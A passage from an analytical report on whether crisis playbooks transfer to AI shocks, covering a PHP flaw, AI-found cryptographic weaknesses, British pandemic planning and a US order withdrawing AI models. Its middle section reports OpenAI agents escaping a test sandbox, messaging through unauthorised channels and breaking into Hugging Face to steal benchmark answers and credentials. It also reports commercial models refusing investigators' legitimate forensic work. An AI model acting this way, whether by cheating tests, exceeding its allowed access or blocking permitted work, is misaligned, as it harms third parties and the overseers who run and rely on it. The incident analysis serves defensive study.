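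By December security specialists were arguing about whether they had overreacted. Irei asked whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Quick patching and precautionary shutdowns probably prevented some attacks. Luck may have helped too. One explanation in Tsai's collection is that the attack worked well against isolated test machines but much less reliably against busy websites. Nobody can tell from the number of recorded attacks how much each factor helped. Going offline for a few hours was still reasonable on 21 October, when operators knew the secret was out but not how reliable the attack would be.

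On the whole, the emergency supports the case that lessons from past crises transfer. The responders and the order of their work were the same as they would be for a flaw found by people, and existing agencies already had the standing to advise shutdowns. The weakest parts of the response were also familiar. There were too few maintainers, nobody had the authority to force a decision, and too many people knew the secret.

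### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses announced on 5 December were harder to fit into the usual process. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them while testing unreleased models and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

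The team that maintains PHP is the obvious first group to tell about a flaw in PHP. An encryption algorithm may be part of thousands of products from unconnected companies, and no single team can repair them all. Telling a government with expertise in cryptography was a reasonable substitute, but it gave that government knowledge that other countries lacked about systems they also use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), American officials did brief Britain's cybersecurity agency.

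Because the companies did not say which algorithms were affected, organisations couldn't tell which of their systems were affected when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners urged faster action on 2 December, and frightened investors sold bitcoin. Naming the algorithms would have helped people set priorities, but it would also have shown attackers where to look before any repair was in place. The companies' silence on methods is easy to defend, but their silence on which algorithms are affected is less clearly justified, and it will become harder to justify as organisations have to decide what to replace first.

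The repair already existed in the newer US *post-quantum* standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers that could one day break some of today's methods. The two companies said the weaknesses did not affect these standards, and both brought their own switch to them forward to the first half of 2027. This is good evidence that a defence built for one threat can work against another, since the standards' designers were not preparing for discoveries by AI.

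Installing the new encryption will take far longer than patching PHP. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, and both ends of each connection have to support the new kind. Messages recorded before the switch remain protected only by the old method. Buch told banks in July that the work might take longer than their other tasks but had to start immediately. She was thinking of the threat from quantum computers and promised a separate letter about it. The December discoveries suggest that banks may have less time than that threat implied.

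Governments also considered slowing the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

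Kapoor and Narayanan draw a similar lesson from earlier American attempts to restrict encryption software. The government eventually dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. That history is a good argument for spreading post-quantum encryption as widely as possible, but a weaker one for publishing the new weaknesses, because the restrictions kept people from a tool that protected them.

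### Whether the wave burns out

Crisis playbooks usually assume that the crisis will end and that people will then recover and learn from it. Sceptics object that AI may keep finding flaws faster than anyone can patch them, so that the emergency never ends. Suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 20 urgent patches a month, and 15 usually arrive. If AI raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year. Even if arrivals then return to 15, the staff can clear only five old patches a month and need another two years to catch up, so the hospital is exposed for three years in total.

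Defenders of the playbook can answer that a proper repair permanently removes a flaw from every copy of the software that receives the patch, whereas a bank has to stop every new phishing message. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, so better tools should eventually find all the serious ones. Programmers keep adding new code, but they can run the same tools on it before release. The ESRB's own forecast that AI will eventually strengthen defences is consistent with this argument. In the hospital example, staff who could install 30 patches a month would never fall behind.

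The reply is convincing about the code but much less so about the computers that run it. PHP's older flaw waited about two years for a decision, but the maintainers then released a patch less than three months after the AI companies' review. DreamHost repaired its whole network within about a day. However, OffSeq lists PHP versions as old as 5.4 as affected, and the fixes go back only to 7.4. A website on an older version can't get the lasting fix until somebody pays for a larger upgrade, which may break other parts of the site.

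Even banks, which are among the best-prepared organisations, leave some problems unfixed for a long time. More than a quarter of the findings from the ECB's 2024 test were still open in June 2026. That share doesn't directly measure a patching backlog, because the findings cover more than patches and banks may have dealt with the worst ones first. Direct figures would do more to settle this dispute than further examples, particularly figures on how many urgent patches are waiting at hospitals, schools and small agencies, and for how long.

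An organisation that falls behind can still limit the damage by patching the most dangerous flaws first. Buch advises banks to assume that intruders will get in and to divide their networks so that one break-in does not expose everything. AI can also help write and test patches, but it can't so easily settle a dispute like the one that delayed PHP's fix, where every option would have broken something for someone. Maintainers need time and authority to make such choices, and the PHP Foundation has asked companies that depend on the language to help pay for its security.

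## The AI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents found and exploited flaws without any person directing the attack, whereas in the PHP emergency people decided what to do with the flaws that AI had helped to find. That makes the intrusion the hardest recent test of whether existing playbooks work on AI shocks. It also allows an unusual comparison between the responses of Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the source of the attack.

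### What the agents were after

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in software it relied on, then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

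The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed, but their recorded reasoning shows that they wrongly assumed the test also checked how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

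Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, when people had first believed that only one or two had. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

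The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. The agents copied test answers and four private code repositories, and collected many passwords and digital keys. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users share. The damage was limited partly because the agents had a narrow goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noticed that the agents sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A criminal with the same access could have deleted data or demanded a ransom, so the modest damage is weak evidence that the response was good.

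### The response at both companies

The table sets the two companies' actions side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert reveals odd activity in the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | Responders find a serious compromise, close the known flaws and restart the tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents break in; on the 13th the security team cuts off their access | Nobody notices that the agents are attacking another company |
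| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion without knowing its source | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Confirms that stolen credentials match | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests and trace the link |
| 21 July | | Admits that its models were responsible |
| 27–28 July | Publishes a detailed technical timeline | Adds a few details to its first statement |
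| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as the outside investigators |

Hugging Face's actions closely fit the standard incident response cycle. It had prepared by keeping detailed logs and using an AI model to sort security alerts, and it detected the intrusion by connecting several of those alerts. On 13 July it contained the attack by cutting off network access. It then fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed what they had left behind, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

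Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. Eleven days later, the company published lessons in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). These steps would all have made sense against a human intruder, and the company took most of them before it knew whose agents had attacked it. This is good support for the premise that playbooks address effects more than causes.

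Detection was the weakest part. Several security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody escalated or connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they took 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Security teams have known for years that intruders often strike on weekends, so this lesson was familiar too.

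### Too much evidence to read

Investigators normally reconstruct an intrusion by reading the logs, but these logs held more than 17,000 actions, many of them failed attempts, which was too many to read by hand. Hugging Face gave the logs to its own AI agents, which did the work in hours instead of the usual days.

AI analysis made the response more thorough as well as faster. The attacking agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials they had collected. noze reports that decoding the traffic revealed the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, the other three-quarters would have stayed valid and the agents could have used them to get back in. The playbook's step of replacing stolen credentials was right, but without AI analysis the team could easily have thought the job was finished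 when it was not.

The evidence was also misleading. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the agents had scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from real malicious software. The team therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee argues that most response plans assume an attacker who pauses between stages, tires of failure and leaves real traces, and that these agents did none of this. He recommends rebuilding from clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct an attacker's path that may be partly fictional.

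Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. His advice is still sensible, and it changes the amount of work in each step more than it changes the steps themselves. It assumes that an organisation has clean copies and can afford to rebuild on that scale.

### AI tools that would not help the responders

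Hugging Face's investigators first gave the attack data to commercial AI models, which the later technical report identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The agents under investigation had been running with reduced safeguards, so for a while the restrictions hampered only the defenders.

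In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, a model helps a fraudster because it lacks context, whereas at Hugging Face the same lack of context led to refusals that hindered a legitimate user. Hugging Face said this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. One incident is also not enough to tell how often such refusals prevent harm.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to test such a model before they need it. A ban on downloadable models, one of the nonproliferation policies that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, would have removed this fallback without preventing the attack, since OpenAI's models were not available for download. However, downloadable models also help criminals,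 who can run them without any safeguards.

Another remedy is for AI companies to approve trusted responders in advance. OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its programme that gives security teams access to its models' hacking abilities, but only after the attack. Prior approval would suit a small hospital that cannot afford the hardware to run a large model. But Lee thinks "an exception process is not a fallback", and he has a point, because the provider might be slow to answer or have an outage. A firm that can afford to run its own model would do well to set one up and get prior approval as well.

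The risk of responders losing their tools is not new, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. The new problem at Hugging Face was that the tools were working normally but would not do the job. An exercise using realistic attack data would reveal this problem in an afternoon, but a tabletop discussion probably would not.

### Finding the source

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whether the intruder had used a commercial model or a downloaded one. It still did not know on 20 July, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

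The two companies made the connection later on 20 July. OpenAI's staff were following up an alert from the day before when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Each company held part of the evidence, and they needed an ordinary exchange of information to combine it.

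That exchange depended on the company running the agents being willing to call. A criminal group would not have called. Attackers can also hide behind other people's accounts, as these agents did without being told to, so a future victim may wait much longer for an answer or never get one.

Not knowing where the agents came from did little to delay Hugging Face in shutting them out, but only OpenAI could switch them off. From 13 to 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained full control of a group of research computers. They had also used four accounts on other online services, whose owners needed a warning. Ending the crisis required knowing its cause, as in Jackson's example of a power cut.

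OpenAI took ten days to shut everything down, even on computers it controlled. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but it then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

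### Why OpenAI's earlier alerts did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the channel, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

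On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, saved the evidence, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about. They reported the flaws to the software's maker, as coordinated disclosure requires. These were the right steps for a break-in, but tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC that night the agents were back on the internet by another route.

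Responders had repaired the software, but the intruders were part of the test, so restarting the test brought them back. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand what the messages between agents meant, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen some of them in May. The company had failed to share information internally. It was also difficult to judge whether an attack was under way, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so signs of an attack can look like the test working as planned. Hugging Face did not have this difficulty because nobody there had authorised the agents' access.

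The victim's playbook therefore worked better than the source's in this incident. Hugging Face was slow to connect its alerts, but it contained the attack on the day its team acted and told the public three days later. OpenAI had warnings for weeks but learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. The outside investigation is little help in checking why, because OpenAI asked for a review of events from 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI's own account of those decisions is fairly believable because it embarrasses the company.

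OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now setting thresholds for raising an alarm, naming the teams that must respond, and deciding who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends that companies name a human owner for each agent and grant shutdown powers in advance. NIST already advises organisations to decide who may shut down equipment, and Microsoft's principles call for early alarms. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June under its existing authority over its own computers. Its plan lacked a rule for recognising when a test had become an emergency, and people experienced in model behaviour may have to help write that rule.

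### An ordinary failure or a warning shot

Marius Horatau, who writes about security engineering, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the incident was mostly an ordinary operational failure. Horatau says OpenAI put models trained to exploit flaws into an environment it had not built to hold hostile software. Supposedly isolated agents shared a service that was connected to the internet. Engineers have struggled with this kind of design for over 30 years and now assume that any isolated environment will eventually fail. Horatau also blames the response, including the decision to let the June test continue and a clean-up that left behind material another model later used to regain control.

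This reading explains very well why the agents got out and why OpenAI took so long to stop them. It also explains much of what happened at Hugging Face, where an old configuration error had given one shared account far too much power. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep makes the related point that people designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and decided to keep going (Muncaster 2026, *OpenAI*).

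OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In its view, capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. A badly designed network can give agents the opportunity to attack, but OpenAI's reading better explains why agents with a test to pass attacked an unrelated company and tried again after OpenAI had closed the first routes. In one example, an agent noted that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

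OpenAI has some interest in calling the attack "unprecedented", because the word makes it sound harder to prevent and makes OpenAI's models sound impressive. But others with less to gain use similar language. An investigator writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls it a major warning shot. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called the attack unprecedented and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

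The most useful evidence comes from a test OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave its models the instructions and software set-up that ChatGPT uses in public, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. This supports Horatau's claim that most of what looked like an AI capability came from the model and its surroundings together. The concern remains, though, because large AI companies run many tests. If one run in ten had led to a break-in before, a hundredfold fall would still leave one in every 1,000.

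The readings disagree less about remedies than about how much those remedies can achieve. OpenAI's report says that security fundamentals remain as vital as ever, and Horatau wants more of them. OpenAI also adds closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to how it trains models, neither of which is in an ordinary security playbook. At a panel hosted by SANS, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged companies to take the attack seriously without rewriting their strategies in a panic. The panel also advised rebuilding incident response within about three months to handle swarms of agents. A similar escape from a well-isolated environment, with responders who acted on the first alert, would be strong evidence for OpenAI's reading. The only case so far involves an environment with known kinds of weakness and a missed alarm, so Horatau's explanation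 is enough to explain most of the failed response, but not the agents' behaviour.

Courts may have to weigh the same question, because it is easier to blame a company for ignoring a familiar danger than for failing to foresee a new one. A public interest group brought the first lawsuit in September, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Narayanan and Kapoor raise causation as a problem for liability, but it was a small one here because the two companies' matching records settled whose agents were responsible. It would be larger if an attacker never came forward, since the victim would have nobody to sue.

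## Britain's influenza plan and COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the country had a plan for pandemic influenza and a reputation as one of the best prepared in the world. The government dropped the plan almost at once and improvised, even though both diseases are respiratory and can infect most of a population. A plan for one ought to fit the other far better than a cybersecurity plan fits a swarm of AI agents, so the case tests whether lessons transfer even between crises that look alike.

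### What the plan assumed

Government risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency from 2005 until just before COVID-19. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) blames much of what went wrong on that focus. The report was the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which Baroness Hallett chairs and which can compel witnesses to give evidence.

The plan was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. Its "reasonable worst case" was a pandemic in which half the population fell ill and, with no effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people died. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. The strategy set local planners the aim of coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks.

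The department did not expect to prevent most infections. Influenza has a short incubation period, typically two to three days, and air travel could carry a new strain around the world before anyone identified it. A vaccine would take at least four to six months. The department concluded that nobody could stop the virus, and that local measures would not even delay it. It relied instead on hygiene, antiviral drugs, antibiotics and eventually a vaccine. Healthy people would carry on as normal, and the government would ask for voluntary cooperation before it considered compulsion.

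This reasoning is plausible for a fast-moving strain of influenza. But the department also said the plans could be adapted to other diseases, such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003. The department noted in the same sentence that SARS had "an altogether different pattern of infectivity".

### What it left out, and why

The strategy did not prepare for testing, contact tracing or compulsory isolation on a large scale. It did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough to reverse the spread. It said that people with few or no symptoms might pass on the virus, but this had little practical effect because finding such people requires tests, and Britain had no system for mass testing.

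The government made these omissions mainly because it planned for only two kinds of outbreak. The table compares its 2019 worst cases with what happened.

| | Pandemic influenza (2019 scenario) | Other new disease (2019 scenario) | COVID-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 | 22 million official cases |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | More than 225,000 by June 2023 |
| Measures against spread | None included in the estimate | Basic contact tracing, which controls the outbreak | Lockdowns, mass testing and tracing, later vaccines |

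Officials had planned either to trace the contacts of a few patients or to endure a disease that nobody could stop. They had no plan for a disease that was too widespread for the existing tracers but that a larger effort might slow. The smaller scenario assumed few patients because the health department based it on SARS alone. The department's expert committee had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak. SARS also lacked the widespread symptomless infection that had been common in influenza pandemics. COVID-19 resembled influenza in some respects and SARS in others, and neither scenario covered that combination.

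Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat, told the Inquiry that planning for many scenarios would have taken more staff than the secretariat had. That is a fair objection to planning for everything, but one extra scenario, for a new virus at pandemic scale, would have exposed the gap. Hallett thinks SARS and the related disease MERS had made such a pandemic foreseeable. Official risk assessments repeatedly stated that a national plan for SARS existed. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received nothing that fitted the description, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

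The gap was visible in February 2016, four years before COVID-19, when health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a paper on South Korea's experience, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never finished the paper or the work on quarantine.

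### Exercise Cygnus

The much larger Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. According to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020), it aimed to test systems "to the extreme". Over three days, it involved more than 950 people from health bodies, 13 government departments, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight of England's local emergency planning groups. They worked from their usual offices where possible and communicated by phone and email. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

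The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Starting that late was a good way to test whether hospitals and mortuaries could cope, but it gave nobody a chance to practise stopping the virus early.

Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, found that the command structures were sound but that plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some organisations relied on what staff remembered from the mild influenza pandemic of 2009. The health service intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them.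 The report set out 22 detailed lessons. Its main advice was to write one overall plan for the response, prepare emergency legislation, study how the public might react, and find ways to expand overstretched services.

By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. In a statement published in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), the government said it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Both accounts can be true, because the government could act on a recommendation without completing it.

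Officials partly blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The board responsible for the Cygnus lessons did not meet for a year from November 2018. But it had already missed its original deadline, so Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay.

Finishing all 22 would have helped care homes and hospitals, but it would probably not have given Britain mass testing. According to the government's statement, Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. When ministers discussed preparedness in February 2017, they asked for plans covering pandemics with different characteristics and for work on more radical measures to control transmission, but the board left both out of its work plan.

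### What carried over

Emergency law is the clearest success. After Cygnus, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill to relax rules that would hamper the response, and the draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. It probably adapted well because it dealt with effects that severe pandemics share, such as overloaded health services. The government claimed that the draft saved time, but Parliament still had to pass it, so it was not quite a pre-authorised power. There was less to adapt where nobody had done the legal work. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, said nobody had prepared at all for health measures at the border, where the UK government controls entry but health powers belong partly to the devolved governments.

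Britain's existing laboratory arrangements were only partly useful against COVID-19. Public Health England was already responsible for developing a test for a new disease, whether or not it was influenza, and passing it to other laboratories, mostly in the health service. However, its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the Inquiry that it had taken no steps to expand laboratory capacity for a surge. It had expected a few hundred cases, so the government had to build mass testing from scratch.

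South Korea had done much more after MERS. It had added isolation beds and built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it was detecting and isolating COVID-19 cases in January 2020. This is good evidence that laboratories built for one disease can help against another. But MERS and COVID-19 are an unusually close match, because coronaviruses cause both. Some of South Korea's preparation might have been less useful against an influenza pandemic.

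Britain had another advantage in its standing scientific committees, which spared ministers from creating an advisory system during the emergency. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said the UK put more early emphasis on research than most comparable countries. But the committees had mostly answered the questions officials gave them. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked it to consider pandemics other than influenza. An existing committee can advise on a new disease within days, but it cannot recover the years it could have spent on such diseases if officials had asked.

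Preparations for an unrelated crisis, a no-deal Brexit, gave the government some help in the pandemic. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister before the pandemic, told the Inquiry that these preparations, known as Yellowhammer, had brought in about 15,000 extra staff who could be moved to the pandemic response. The government had also learned more about supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. Dowden was defending a decision that had delayed pandemic planning, so he had reason to stress the benefits. Even so, spare staff and medicines are useful in most emergencies, and they may have helped more than some of the written pandemic planning.

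### Two readings of the failure

Critics of the playbook approach can argue that a near match is more dangerous than no match. If Britain had planned only for floods, ministers would have known immediately that they needed a different plan. The influenza plan looked close enough that few people examined the differences, and officials described the country as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that that assumption had not worked well in practice. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake in July 2026, when they treated their own agents' activity as an ordinary break-in.

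Defenders of the case for transfer reply that the strategy was a bad plan even for influenza, so its failure shows little about whether lessons transfer. Hancock called accepting mass infection a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in criticising the plan, since he had been responsible for it for about 18 months before the pandemic and Hallett includes him among those to blame. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Whitty said he "half" agreed. The 2009 influenza pandemic had been too mild to reveal the problem.

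Defenders also point out that the most useful preparations were the least specific. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, both told the Inquiry that Britain needed general capabilities it could combine in different ways. The government seems to have accepted this, because in March 2026 it replaced the 2011 strategy with one subtitled "building our capabilities".

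The strategy as written clearly failed to transfer to COVID-19. People coped by abandoning it, and Woolhouse described lockdown as "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) says that the government neither applied the strategy nor adapted it, so nobody knows how much harm a serious attempt to adapt it would have prevented.

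The defenders' explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures better. The parts that failed relied on the belief that one particular disease could not be stopped, while the draft laws, laboratories and committees did not rely on it. But general capabilities are not enough, because planners still need a range of scenarios to work out how large each capability should be. Hammond said the old system was already meant to identify capabilities and adapt them quickly. Britain did have contact tracers, but too few, because planners had sized the capability for a scenario with very few patients.

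### Carrying the lessons to cybersecurity

In *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, Shostack and Dykstra (2024) try to apply the lessons of COVID-19 to computer security. They define a pandemic-scale cyber event mainly by how people have to respond. Such an event either forces every member of a large group to live or do business differently for a month or more, or violates an assumption people have long relied on. An example is a flaw that required replacing thousands of the internet's core routers faster than manufacturers could build new ones. They exclude the CrowdStrike outage because most people had to follow instructions only once, and they think no cyber event has yet matched COVID-19.

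They draw six lessons, mostly from a book by a group of American experts on the response to COVID-19:

- Responders need trustworthy statistics, and the systems that collect them must exist beforehand.
- Informal networks of experts can achieve more than official channels.
- Unclear responsibilities slow everyone down.
- Communication has to be clear, and it may have to work without the internet.
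- Existing plans may not tell people what to do.
- Other problems, such as poverty or an economic crisis, make the emergency worse.

These lessons seem to carry over easily, probably because none of them depends on biology. They are also about as general as Microsoft's four principles for AI incidents, and no large cyber event has tested them. The fifth lesson is the most useful here. The American pandemic playbook was too vague to act on, while Britain's was tied too closely to one scenario, so a planner who fixes one fault can easily introduce the other.

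Shostack and Dykstra consider only the United States and do not judge how likely such an event is. Computers have some advantages over people, since software makers regularly issue repairs and staff can often reinstall a damaged machine. But almost every computer can reach every other, and a digital threat may not give the three months of warning that they think COVID-19 gave. They name the failure of a major cryptographic algorithm as the most obvious candidate for a violated assumption. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 could become an example if organisations have to replace much of their encryption quickly.

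They also list questions a playbook should answer, such as how to protect the people doing the repairs and what recovery would look like, rather than drafting one themselves. They think a plan for a pandemic-scale event cannot simply be a larger version of a company's existing playbook. Britain's experience with contact tracing supports this view. Tracing was the right step for a few hundred cases and for millions, but tracing millions required new laboratories, a new workforce and places for people to isolate, none of which the government could create in the first weeks.

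## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced AI models. The restrictions lasted 18 days. US officials had no law for stopping an AI model, so they used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. British officials, by contrast, had drafted an emergency law before COVID-19 arrived.

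### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in this part of it authorised compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out or the review period was too short to find the risks.

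The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's older models kept running, so customers could fall back on those.

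The models came back in stages. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent the letter, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", Axios reported. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic had added new safeguards by then, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

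On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration approved in July. Adam Conner describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

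"De facto licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best products overnight is unlikely to feel free to refuse the next request. However, the evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and the framework, which outsiders cannot read, might be looser in practice.

### What is known of the reasons

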